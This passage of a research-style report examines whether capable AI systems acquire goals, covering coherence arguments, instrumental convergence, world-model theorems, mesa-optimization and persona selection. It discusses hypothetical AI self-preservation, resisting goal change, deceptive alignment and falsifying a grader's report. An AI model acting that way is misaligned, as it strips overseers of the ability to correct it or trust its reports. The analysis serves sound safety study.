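A drinker who knows about all three offers in advance can avoid paying for all three by working backward. At the last trade, the drinker would pay to swap B for A. Accepting the second trade therefore leads to A at a total cost of 3, but the drinker would rather keep C at a cost of 1. So the drinker pays once, for C, and refuses the rest.

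Gustafsson responds with a sequence of offers that works even on a drinker who foresees the later ones. The drinker holds A, and the first offer is to pay 1, keep A and stop trading. If the drinker refuses, the second offer is to swap A for B. If the drinker refuses that too, the last offer is to swap A for C. The drinker would take C over A at the last step, so the second step is a choice between B and C, and the drinker would take B. The first step is then a choice between paying 1 to keep A and ending up with B, and the drinker pays. The drinker could have kept A for free by refusing every offer.

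### Incomplete and inconsistent agents

Gustafsson finds money pumps against agents that violate Completeness, Transitivity or Independence, but only something close to one for Continuity. He also aims to show what rationality requires, whereas the coherence argument depends on a prediction about what capable machines will be like. Thornley argues that this prediction fails for Completeness.

An agent may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If it were indifferent between them, it would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. If it still has no preference when the dollar is added, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete. Such an agent could lose a dollar by trading the egg and the dollar for the album, and then trading the album for the egg alone.

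But the agent's preferences don't require it to make both swaps. It can follow the rule of never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. After swapping the egg and the dollar for the album, it keeps the album rather than swapping it for the egg alone. Thornley shows that this rule protects the agent from every money pump for Completeness. The agent also never has to act against a preference if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can reason backward from them. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms assume complete preferences, so they don't apply to this agent either.

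Gustafsson assumes that a choice should depend only on the options still available. Under Thornley's rule, a choice also depends on options that are gone. Which of these is rational matters less for predicting AI than for philosophy, because programmers could easily give a system a record of the offers it has refused. That system would be hard to exploit without being an expected-utility maximizer.

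The second step of the coherence argument, that capable agents won't leave themselves open to loss, is also doubtful. Three company directors might rank three projects as X, Y, Z; as Z, X, Y; and as Y, Z, X. Each ranking is consistent, but by majority vote the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Boards still vote by majority, and rivals don't use such cycles to drain their companies through a series of trades. To exploit a cycle, somebody has to know about it, control the right goods and want to trade. Anyone able to do this could usually gain as much by lying, and consistent preferences don't protect against lies. Checking every preference against every other also takes computation that a system could put to better use. Training and competition probably remove the inconsistencies that harm a system most, but this falls well short of full coherence.

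### Coherence without a goal

Rohin Shah raised a more basic objection, which applies even if capable systems do maximize expected utility. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) restates it using the example of a creature that twitches on the ground. We can define a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the creature actually does, given the history of the world up to that moment, and 0 to anything else. The creature maximizes this function. We can define such a function for any behavior, so we can't predict what a system will do, or conclude that it has a goal, just from knowing that it maximizes some utility function.

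The trick can even excuse the coffee drinker's choices, since he might enjoy that series of trades. Some apparent money pumps are harmless. As Grace points out, an airline does not exploit a traveler who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. Gustafsson recognizes that fine enough distinctions between outcomes could excuse any choice, so he treats two outcomes as the same if rationality requires indifference between them. He argues that it does require indifference between paying for A and paying for A when one could have kept it for free. This blocks the excuse, but it relies on a judgment about what an agent may reasonably care about, which the four axioms do not supply and an AI system need not share.

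In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace proposes two reasons to expect a connection. Coherence can make some kinds of behavior more likely without ruling any out, and it concerns what is inside a system as well as what it does. She compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. The first couple is happy to sit there, while the second is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second couple has a reason to change something and will probably drive off eventually.

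Her example is an AI assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for evening access that the $5 membership already covered. If the assistant actually has three preferences, for a membership, for a better membership and for saving money, and weighs them differently from one choice to the next, it is wasting money by its own standards, even though an observer could invent a utility function that makes this sequence optimal. The assistant or its makers may correct the inconsistency, or customers may switch to a more consistent rival.

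Grace expects such corrections to make a system more goal-directed on average, because a system that sometimes pushes for an outcome and sometimes against it has less effect on the world than one that pushes consistently in one direction. A company that cycles through three chief executives with different priorities wastes effort in the same way. She also expects a corrected system to resemble the original. If an agent values a red ball at between ten and fifteen blue ones, correction is more likely to settle it on twelve than to give it an unrelated goal such as twitching.

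Grace doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed. Nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is, though researchers have begun to measure how consistent language models are. Grace notes that humans are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years. She also accepts that coherence arguments may not apply to a system that has nothing like preferences. This limits their support for the claim that goals are inevitable, because pressure toward coherence can organize a system's existing, conflicting preferences into something more like a goal but doesn't explain where those preferences came from.

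Training can partly explain why capable systems develop goals. If a grader scores the outcome of a task, behavior that goes in circles scores badly, and training tends to replace it with behavior that makes progress. Because the push toward a goal comes from rewarding outcomes, this supports the claim that training on long, hard tasks tends to produce goals, but not the claim that capability makes them inevitable.

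### Long tasks and staying on target

Some AI safety researchers set preferences aside and argue directly from what long tasks demand.

1. A long task in the real world runs into obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. A system that drifts toward something else after each obstacle will not finish.
3. A system that reliably finishes must therefore keep returning to the same target.
4. Returning to a target despite obstacles is what it means to want something, in the behavioral sense.

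The argument holds that becoming able to finish long tasks and coming to want things are nearly the same development, so we should not expect the first without the second. It makes no claim about feelings or about how the system works inside.

Arithmetic illustrates the third step. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each step has a 1 percent chance of going wrong, and any uncorrected failure ruins the task. If the failures are independent, the chance of success is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. If the system notices and repairs nine failures in ten, the chance of an uncorrected failure at each step falls to 0.1 percent, and the chance of success rises to 0.999^100, or about 90 percent.

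| Steps | No repair | Nine failures in ten repaired | Ninety-nine in a hundred repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |

A system that can't repair failures almost never completes the 1,000-step task. Developers could instead make each step more reliable, but in an unpredictable world they can't foresee every way a step might fail. To repair a failure, something has to detect that the work has gone wrong, which requires some standard for how the work should go.

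The conclusion that capability requires goals follows almost directly from the definition of a goal used here, which includes adjusting to obstacles. A system that completes long tasks despite obstacles has a goal in this sense while it is working. The argument is much weaker evidence that the goal is the system's own or that it lasts beyond the task.

An agent might move a company's database to a new server on Monday and plan a conference on Tuesday. To finish on Monday, it has to keep returning to the database whatever goes wrong. On Tuesday, returning to the database would make it worse at its job. Success on both days therefore favors a general skill at getting past obstacles, combined with a target that changes from task to task. A goal that persisted across both days would fit this behavior only if it were something like "complete whatever task I have", or if the agent did its tasks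 as a means to something else. The agent could have such a goal, but it doesn't need one to succeed.

The repair can also come from outside the trained network. A developer can write a script that runs tests after every step and prompts the model to try again when a test fails. Together, the script and model correct deviations from the target, but the model may only be fixing the immediate problem. This arrangement will probably work less well as tasks become more open-ended, because many failures are too unusual for a script written in advance to handle. The model would then have to direct more of the process itself.

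Longer tasks also narrow the practical difference between a goal for one task and a lasting goal. An agent running a year-long project keeps its target for a year, during which somebody may want to cancel the project. Proponents warn that an agent skilled at removing obstacles would treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle, but that depends on its target. An agent with the target "finish the project unless the manager cancels it" needs just as much persistence when servers break, but has no reason to work around the manager. The length of the task does not settle whether training produces a target with this exception.

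### Survival as a means to other goals

The instrumental convergence argument is an attempt to predict what a capable agent will do without knowing its final goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro expected all advanced AI systems to have a set of "basic drives" unless someone explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom built his account of convergent instrumental reasons on the same idea, but he avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. For example, filing a tax return is a convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies because it prevents trouble that would interfere with almost anything else they want, but nobody has a drive to do it.

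For self-preservation, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. An agent has a final goal that extends into the future.
2. The goal is more likely to come about if the agent is still there to work on it.
3. The agent is intelligent enough to recognize this.
4. It therefore has a reason to keep itself running, even if it places no value on its own survival.

Bostrom applies the same reasoning to the goal itself. An agent whose final goal changes will stop working toward the present one, so it has a reason to prevent the change. He thinks preserving its goal may matter more than survival for a software agent, which could make exact copies of itself and lose little when one copy stops. He allows for exceptions, such as an agent that adopts a new final goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it enough to make a deal.

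Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a founder of modern neural-network research, argued in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will derive the goal of survival, even if nobody gives it that goal. The agent will realize, he said, that it has to survive to achieve the goals people did give it.

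Bostrom's version starts with an agent that already has a final goal, and Hinton's starts with one that has "the goals we gave it". Instrumental convergence therefore can't show that capability produces goals in a system that has none. It can only show how an existing goal may lead to instrumental goals, including some that nobody intended. Supporting the inevitability claim also requires an account of where final goals come from.

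Even when an agent has a goal, its reason to avoid shutdown can be strong or weak. Suppose an agent has a 0.9 probability of success if it keeps running and will fail if it is shut down first. With a 20 percent chance of shutdown, its overall probability of success is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, so preventing shutdown would add 0.18. For a ten-minute booking task with the same 0.9 probability but a one in 10,000 chance of shutdown, prevention would add only 0.00009. Almost any drawback of resisting, such as lost time or the risk of alarming the user, would outweigh that. The reason to avoid shutdown becomes substantial when goals extend over long periods and shutdown is a real prospect, which also makes it important to know whether a system's goals end with the task.

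Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that the argument rests on a mistaken assumption about how intelligence works. If you ask someone to fetch coffee, they don't start by accumulating all the world's resources and making sure that nobody can interfere. Mitchell also pointed out that people don't worry that Sora, a video generator, will try to avoid being switched off before it finishes a video. She thinks people suspect chatbots of a survival instinct because chatbots use language so well.

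The coffee example is a good reply to the claim that an agent will pursue every instrumental reason to the extreme. People have many goals that limit one another, and fetching coffee is too small a task to justify much preparation. But the example does not show that instrumental reasons are absent, since someone sent for coffee will still take money and go to another café if the first is closed. Sora is a weaker example because a system that produces a video without planning how to act in the world doesn't satisfy the argument's premises. An agent with a long project and a bank account comes closer to satisfying them, and Mitchell herself warned that systems with such access could have catastrophic effects even if they were only role-playing.

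Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist at the Basque research foundation Ikerbasque, raises a more fundamental objection. He works in the enactive approach, which starts from how living things maintain themselves. A cell's metabolism makes the parts that sustain it, including the membrane that separates the cell from its surroundings. The cell has to take in food while still holding together, so it must regulate what it lets in, and things in its environment become good or bad for it. On this account, caring about anything begins with having a body that will fall apart unless it keeps acting.

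Di Paolo told the magazine that to care about its survival, an AI system would need a similar organization, with parts that depend on one another and on the outside world and that might not hold together. He imagines a robot that loses its skills when it doesn't practice them and overheats when it does. The robot could not be indifferent to what it does, and if asked to take on a task, it might suggest waiting until tomorrow. Its first concern would be to go on existing. Language models have no such organization, since their structure does not depend on what they write. In the enactive approach, survival has to come before any other goal, so it can't arise as a subgoal of an assigned task.

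Reinforcement learning complicates the comparison with a cell a little, because a model's outputs affect how training changes it. But the weights stay intact if the updates stop, so the two are still very different.

Di Paolo and Hinton mostly address different questions. Di Paolo explains what it would take for survival to matter to a system as an end in itself. Hinton's argument requires only that a system act to keep running because doing so helps with something else. A chess program protects its king without having anything at stake, and an agent could similarly copy its files to a second server. If Di Paolo is right, greater capability alone won't give a language model survival as a final goal. But he has not shown that the model won't act to prevent a shutdown, and researchers have tested that directly in experiments with agents.

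### World models and the goals that someone supplies

Unlike money pumps and instrumental convergence, the last argument relies on a theorem about competent behavior. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) asked whether an agent could become good at many different goals without learning how its environment works. They define a world model as an estimate, with limited error, of the probability that taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. Researchers also apply the term to video generators and learned simulators, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out.

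The theorem makes these assumptions about the environment:

- It has a finite number of states and at least two actions.
- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- The probabilities do not change over time.
- The agent can observe the state fully.

The agent is a deterministic policy that chooses an action based on the history so far and a goal. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach this state, then that one", or a choice among several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent must also be competent, meaning that for every goal of depth *n* or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best policy would succeed 80 percent of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72 percent of the time.

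Under these assumptions, anyone who can observe how the agent responds to different goals can work out the environment's probabilities to within

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability. If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.24 for agents competent at goals of depth 11, about 0.07 at depth 101 and about 0.02 at depth 1,001. The more steps an agent can handle, the more accurate the information about the environment that its policy must contain.

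The proof works by offering the agent either-or goals. Suppose a lever opens a door with an unknown probability, and we want to infer that probability from the agent's behavior.

1. Give the agent a goal that it can satisfy in either of two ways. It can first turn left and then pull the lever 100 times, with the door opening at most *k* times. Or it can first turn right and then pull the lever 100 times, with the door opening more than *k* times.
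2. Observe which way it turns. A competent agent will usually choose the alternative that is more likely to succeed.
3. Repeat with different values of *k*. If the agent turns right for values below about 70 and left for values above, the door opens on roughly 70 percent of pulls.

The agent's choices imply a probability, even though the agent never reports one. The proof requires competence at only a small set of these either-or goals, not at every possible goal.

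Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents trained on more experience could handle deeper goals, and the method recovered a more accurate model of the environment from their behavior. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's competence condition, but the model's average error still fell at about the rate the theorem predicts.

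The result does not apply to agents that care only about the immediate next step. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal while its behavior reveals nothing about the environment's probabilities. For other agents, they say the theorem shows that the policy contains this information, but not that the agent uses it to plan or knows anything in a deeper sense.

The theorem concerns "goal-directed" agents, but it doesn't prove that capable systems have goals of their own, because the goal is an input to the policy that an experimenter chooses. Richens and colleagues compare their result with two familiar problems. Planning finds a policy from a world model and a goal, while inverse reinforcement learning finds a goal from a policy and a world model. Their method finds a world model from a policy and a goal. Since the method requires a goal as input, it can't show whether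 the agent would pursue anything if nobody supplied one.

The theorem makes one part of the argument about dangerous goals more plausible. An accurate world model is useful for almost any objective, so a system trained on many assigned tasks may already have the knowledge it would need to pursue a different goal effectively. But a world model by itself only predicts the results of actions and includes no preference among them.

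*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the original assumptions, so its theorems also cover agents that act partly at random and environments that the agent can't fully observe. This brings them closer to real systems. For random agents, the failure rate δ has to be below one half. In the lever example, one of the two alternatives always comes true if the agent carries out the rest of the task perfectly, so an agent that picks its first turn by tossing a coin succeeds half the time, whatever the probability of the door opening. An agent could therefore succeed half the time while revealing nothing. Random agents that do better than that must still contain a world model, though their behavior reveals a less accurate one.

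Cifuentes also showed that the agent can be less general than the first theorem assumed. It only needs to be competent at goals that combine two alternatives, and the error then shrinks in proportion to log *n* / *n*, faster than the original 1/√*n*. These extensions strengthen the argument that a capable agent must learn about its world, but the agent in all of them is still a policy that is given its goals.

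## How reward could produce a goal, and which goal

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms by which a system trained by reward could acquire a goal of its own, but they disagree about which goal would result. Neither instrumental convergence nor the world-model theorem explains how a system could acquire such a goal.

### Learned search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the purpose a system serves from any goal it pursues. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a person searched through possible designs and picked one that worked, but the cap doesn't search for anything. The paper calls a system an optimizer only if it searches through options, such as plans, for ones that score well on an objective stored inside it. Training is an optimizer in this sense because it searches for good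 weights. If the trained network also searches, there are two optimizers with two objectives, and developers wrote only the training objective. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta".

Training could instead fill the network with stored habits. A few fixed rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a network that plays it has no need to search. To show when search pays off, Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model that measures the work of choosing well in bits, where each bit halves the remaining options. Training has *P* bits to spend on *N* kinds of situation, each of which requires different behavior. Building a search routine costs *f(x)* of those bits, but the routine then contributes *x* bits in whatever situation comes up. The total available in each situation is

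(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose *P* is 1,000 and a search routine takes up 500 bits and contributes 10 bits in each kind of situation. With 10 kinds of situation, habits alone supply 1,000 / 10 = 100 bits in each, while the network with search supplies 500 / 10 + 10 = 60. With 100 kinds, habits alone supply 10 bits and the network with search supplies 15. More varied training therefore favors search. The model exaggerates this effect by assuming that habits learned in one situation are useless in the others.

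A preference for simple networks also favors search. The full list of turns through a long maze takes more space to store than a general method for finding paths, so training might produce the general method even if the network sees only one maze. But search is slower than habit, and training may never reach it because training improves a network in small steps, and half a search routine may earn no extra reward. Developers can reduce the need for learned search by programming the search themselves, as they did in the strongest programs for chess and Go.

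Hubinger and colleagues were writing about future systems, but today's language-model agents meet several of the conditions they thought would favor search, including varied tasks and the ability to save intermediate work. These agents also learn from human text, and a network that predicts how people make plans could use the same computation to make its own. Learned search is therefore plausible in these agents, but only evidence from inside the network could show that it guides their behavior. Hubinger and colleagues also say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective.

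### Learning from later consequences

*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) gives a philosophical argument, which doesn't depend on search, that reinforcement learning can give a system goals and supervised learning cannot. In supervised learning, the system is shown the correct output for each input. AlexNet, an image classifier, was trained this way, and whether it labels a picture "panda" or "bear" has no effect on which picture comes next. DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games from the score, has to deal with the effects of its own moves. For example, a move that earns no points may be the only way to reach a part of the game where points can be earned.

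DQN uses a method called Q-learning, which keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each action, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of this error:

R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward just received, s′ is the new state and a′ is the best action there. γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose an agent can either eat a crumb worth 5, which ends the episode, or open a door, which earns nothing but leads to cheese worth 10. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each update corrects the whole error.

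1. The agent tries the crumb, and its estimate for eating the crumb rises to 5.
2. In another episode it happens to open the door and eat the cheese. Its estimate for eating the cheese rises to 10.
3. The next time it opens the door, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0, so its estimate for opening the door rises to 9.
4. The agent now prefers the door to the crumb.

The agent has learned to open the door because of what opening it leads to later. Butlin holds that a system is an agent with goals only if it learned its behavior through a process that is sensitive to these later effects and promotes success over a whole episode. A classifier has a function, as a heart does, but no goal. A language model that has only been pretrained has no goals either, because its predictions don't change the text it sees next in training. By the same standard, a model trained by reinforcement on multi-step tasks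 does have goals.

This account depends on a system's history. If engineers used supervised learning to train a network to copy DQN's moves, Butlin would deny that the copy is an agent. Under this report's definition of a goal, the copy would have a goal if DQN did, because it would get around the same obstacles. Butlin mainly explains what makes it correct to judge a system's actions as successes or failures, and says that the account does not distinguish goal-directed behavior from habit. The account therefore supports the claim that training can produce goals, but only in a minimal sense of "goal", and it doesn't predict what the agent would do if somebody moved the cheese.

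### Reward strengthens what produced it

Drexler argued in 2019 that reinforcement-learning systems do not seek their rewards. For example, developers often speed up learning by adding small rewards for getting closer to a target, even though getting closer has no value in itself.

Other AI safety researchers later developed this into an argument about what an update does inside a network. Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a bin. The update strengthens the computations that just led the robot to recognize the trash, pick it up and find the bin. It doesn't create a desire for the button to be pressed. A robot that later works out what the button does has a reason to press it only if it already cares about reward. A robot that cares about clean floors has a reason to leave the button alone, because rewarding itself for pressing it could train it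 to press the button and ignore trash.

Training that selects for high reward need not eventually produce systems that want reward. It selects just as strongly for wanting anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward exactly when the floor becomes clean, a robot that wants clean floors will score as well as one that wants reward.

The argument works best for methods that adjust a policy directly. It applies less well to a system such as PlaNet, which predicts reward and chooses plans with high predicted reward. Pretraining also weakens the argument. The trash robot starts with no concept of reward, whereas a language model has been trained on text about rewards, graders and AI systems that exploit them. It may reason about the grader during its first task, and if that earns more reward, training will reinforce the habit. The argument therefore shows that reward-seeking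 isn't automatic, but it can't rule out reward-seeking, which researchers have begun to measure during training.

Exploiting a flaw in a grader is also weak evidence that a model wants reward. A model that writes the expected test answers into its code may have learned that this is how to complete coding tasks. A better test would let the model choose between getting a high score without doing the task and doing the task without getting a score.

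### How little reward can separate two goals

If reward does not automatically become the goal, something else must determine which goal training produces. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door, in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things behave identically in these mazes. Now suppose 2 percent of the mazes have a blue door and a red crate somewhere else. If both agents always reach their targets, the door-seeker averages a reward of 1.00 and the red-seeker averages 0.98.

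A small difference in skill can outweigh that gap of 0.02. If the door-seeker reaches its target 90 percent of the time and the red-seeker 95 percent, the red-seeker has the wrong goal but earns the higher average reward, 0.931 (0.98 × 0.95) compared with 0.90.

The gap also affects how quickly training can correct a goal. Suppose a single weight, *z*, sets the probability *p* that the agent goes for the door rather than the red thing, with p = 1 / (1 + e^−z). If the targets differ in a fraction *d* of the mazes, the average reward is 1 − d(1 − p). Increasing *z* raises the average reward at a rate of

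d · p · (1 − p)

When *p* is 0.5, the rate is 0.005 if *d* is 0.02 and 0.25 if the targets differ in every maze. With a step size of 1 and updates that follow the average exactly, the number of updates needed to raise *p* from 50 to 90 percent is as follows.

| Mazes where the targets agree | Gap in average reward | Updates needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 13 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 27 |
| 98% | 0.02 | About 660 |
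| 100% | 0 | No number is enough |

When the targets always agree, the rate is 0 for every value of *p*, so reward doesn't change the agent's mixture of goals, however long it trains on the same mazes. The outcome then depends on other influences, such as which goal the network can represent more simply and what it learned before.

These influences may favor a proxy, something that correlates with reward in training but isn't what the developers wanted. In another example from Hubinger and colleagues, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. A system whose goal is to press the button and one whose goal is light will both press it as often as they can. The ten-second delay before the reward is evidence that the reward depends on the lamp, but training selects only on behavior, which is the same for both systems. Pressing the button is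 also the easier goal to learn, since the system doesn't need to know how the button affects the lamp. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect systems to become good at pursuing proxies first and perhaps move toward the intended goal later.

Developers can make it easier to separate the goals by adding training situations in which they lead to different behavior. An agent trained only on mazes with a blue door and a red crate would be in the top row of the table. But it is hard to think of the right situations. Hubinger and colleagues suggest measuring a goal's complexity by the number of bits needed to describe it. The number of simpler rivals then grows exponentially with the length of the description. A 10-bit goal has about 1,000 shorter rivals and a 20-bit goal about a million, though most would earn too little reward to matter. Experiments on small agents, including one trained to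 collect a coin, have tested which goal an agent learns when the training situations don't separate them.

### Goals that survive by scoring well

Adding such situations works only if a system pursues its goal openly. A sufficiently capable system might not, because it may have the reason Bostrom describes to protect its goal from change. If its goal extends beyond the current episode, and it understands that training will change that goal if it scores badly, it has a reason to score well now, whatever the goal is.

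Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a system on a small grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its goal is to reach corner B as many times as possible over five episodes. Only the first two episodes are training. If it goes to B in the first episode, training replaces its goal, and it reaches B once in total. If it goes to A twice, it keeps its goal and can reach B three times. They call this deceptive alignment.

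In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo (2025) considers a broader version in which almost any goal would motivate good performance in training, so the system ends up with whichever of these goals is simplest or most natural. If this is right, a high score is weaker evidence of the intended goal when the system is more capable. Two goals that would otherwise lead to different behavior in 2 percent of episodes could lead to the same behavior in all of them, because a system with either goal would deliberately do what the grader rewards.

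The argument explains how a goal could survive training, but not how it would arise. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear what would produce a goal that extends across updates. They think the most plausible cause is training on tasks that require such a goal, such as those where actions in one episode permanently affect later ones. An agent that books flights in separate ten-minute sessions would not need one.

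Training is also gradual. A system that doesn't yet understand its situation will pursue its goal openly, so the updates will act on that goal directly. By the time the system could deceive anyone, its goal may already be close to the intended one. Hubinger and colleagues reply that a close match may not be enough. Once the system behaves well for strategic reasons, its goal no longer affects its score, so training does little to correct the goal further.

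The order in which a system acquires its traits therefore matters. A language model learns about AI training from text, probably before it has any stable long-term goal. It also learns what people mean by helpfulness and honesty, so training could base its goals on those concepts before it has any goal to hide. But if a long-term goal appeared later, the model would already have learned how to protect that goal from training.

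Simplicity doesn't clearly favor intended or unintended goals. There are far more unintended goals, and some are probably simpler, but "do the task" is a simple goal for a network that already understands the task. A system with a hidden goal also has to work out why doing the task would serve that goal, which takes extra computation. Hubinger and colleagues accept that deception might have this disadvantage. We don't know how training balances simplicity against computation, so the argument gives a reason to distrust high scores but no estimate of how often high-scoring systems have another goal.

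### Specifications, intentions, reward and proxies

Kokotajlo lists the goals that training might give a future AI system that automates AI research. The list comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. To see how the main candidates differ, suppose an agent looks after a company's file server. Its written rules tell it to ask before deleting any file. Its developers want to keep the disk tidy without losing anything that people need. In training, a grader scored it by how much free space the server reported.

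The agent might adopt the written specification as its goal. Developers use the specification to guide training, so its content can directly influence the network. But graders can reward behavior that violates the specification. For example, a grader that can't tell whether a model is honest may reward it for appearing honest.

The agent might instead adopt the developers' intentions, even where these conflict with the written rules. A capable model can understand what its developers meant, but that doesn't give it a reason to want the same thing. Hundreds of employees may also differ in their intentions, which affect training less directly than the written rules do.

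Kokotajlo thinks a distorted version of either goal is quite likely. A model told always to be honest may learn a loose reading of "honest" that lets it finish more tasks. A model told to act in humanity's interest may learn to assume that its assigned work serves that interest, because reconsidering takes time and could lead it to refuse tasks that earn reward.

Reward itself remains a candidate goal. A system with any other goal may sometimes score lower than one that aims directly at the score, and training would then push it toward reward-seeking. Kokotajlo answers that these cases may be too rare to matter in a finite amount of training. Developers could detect a reward-seeker by offering it high scores for obviously forbidden behavior.

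A proxy could be something specific, such as free disk space, or something useful for many tasks, such as information or resources. Kokotajlo describes how an instrumental goal that is useful for many tasks might become final. At first, a model gathers resources because it reasons that they will help with its task. This reasoning uses computation every time and occasionally gets in the way, so training gradually removes it and leaves the tendency to gather resources.

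A system could also have a mixture of these goals. In a weighted mixture, it trades one goal against another, like a person who gives a tenth of their income to charity. In an if-else mixture, it pursues one goal under some conditions and a different goal under others, like a company that follows its mission when the mission clearly applies and otherwise pursues profit.

Kokotajlo and two colleagues each estimated how likely each candidate was to feature prominently in such a system's behavior. They gave reward 50, 5 and 20 percent, and proxies 50, 80 and 50 percent. All three gave if-else mixtures at least 80 percent. These are guesses by people who describe themselves as extremely uncertain, and their disagreement about reward shows that the arguments leave much unsettled.

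### Characters learned in pretraining

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, trace an assistant's goals to pretraining. To predict a story, a language model has to keep track of what its characters want. The researchers propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The assistant's behavior then depends largely on this character's traits, including its goals.

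The forum version of the post, *the persona selection model*, describes later training as an update on evidence about the character. Suppose a model starts with a 98 percent probability that the Assistant is a careful programmer and a 2 percent probability that it is malicious. The careful programmer would put a security flaw in a piece of code 1 percent of the time, and the malicious one 80 percent of the time. After one training example with a flaw, the probability of malice is

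(0.02 × 0.80) / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.01)

or about 62 percent. If the user had asked for insecure code, and both characters would have written it 90 percent of the time, the probability would stay at 2 percent.

Experiments show the same pattern. Marks and colleagues cite work in which a model trained to write insecure code produced statements about wanting to harm people in unrelated conversations. This broader change did not appear when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. In another experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, for example by giving the number of U.S. states as 38. In a version of GPT-4o that had become malicious in this way, researchers found internal activity that strongly controlled the bad behavior. The same activity appeared when the model processed quotations from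 morally questionable characters.

The model explains these results well, but many of them were known before Marks and colleagues set it out. They suggest that when an assistant makes a mistake no human would make, the network is trying to play the character and failing. This may be true, but such flexibility makes the model harder to refute.

They leave open whether all of an assistant's goals belong to the character. At one extreme, the underlying network has alien goals and plays the Assistant to achieve them. At the other, the network has no goals of its own and only runs the character, as an operating system runs a program. In between, training might create a simple mechanism for switching between characters. A network trained to keep users talking could learn to switch whenever a user seemed bored, so that the whole system pursued engagement even though none of its characters had that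 goal.

In one of their own experiments, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user was about to flip a coin. Heads meant that the model would solve a problem about dice, and tails meant that it would help poison a city's water. Asked to continue the user's message, the model wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Over many versions of the test, the model from before this later training usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had affected text that was supposed to be the user's. This counts against the view that the trained model is still only a neutral predictor, but it could mean either that the network has preferences of its own or that the character's traits affect what the network writes for others.

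### What each candidate predicts

The candidate goals lead to different behavior on the file server when, for example, the disk fills up with worthless temporary files at night and nobody is available to give permission.

| Goal | What the agent does | What would distinguish it elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Written specification | Waits for permission | It follows the text even when the developers would clearly want an exception |
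| Developers' intentions | Deletes the temporary files and nothing else | It breaks the letter of a rule to serve its purpose |
| Reward | Raises the reported free space, by falsifying the report if that is easiest | Its behavior changes with its beliefs about what the grader checks |
| Proxy, such as free space | Deletes the temporary files and keeps going | It pursues the proxy even when this lowers its score |
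| Weighted mixture | Deletes more or less depending on the risk | It shifts gradually as the stakes change |
| If-else mixture | Waits if the rule clearly applies, and otherwise pursues the score | It switches abruptly when a condition changes |
| Character from pretraining | Does what that kind of character would do | Training on one trait also changes others that usually go with it |

A single behavior can't show which goal an agent has. An agent that waits for permission may value the rule, expect a grader to check that it waited, or be playing a cautious character. To tell these apart, experimenters have to vary one thing at a time, such as the wording of the rule or what the agent believes about the grader.

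The persona account can be combined with the others, since a character may want to follow rules or please its developers. Kokotajlo expects training to first produce roughly the intended character, and reinforcement learning on long tasks to then distort it, by making its idea of honesty less strict or turning useful habits into final goals. If the character still controls behavior, its traits should change during this training in combinations familiar from people and fiction. If proxies take over, behavior should increasingly follow whatever the graders rewarded, even if no recognizable character would care about it.

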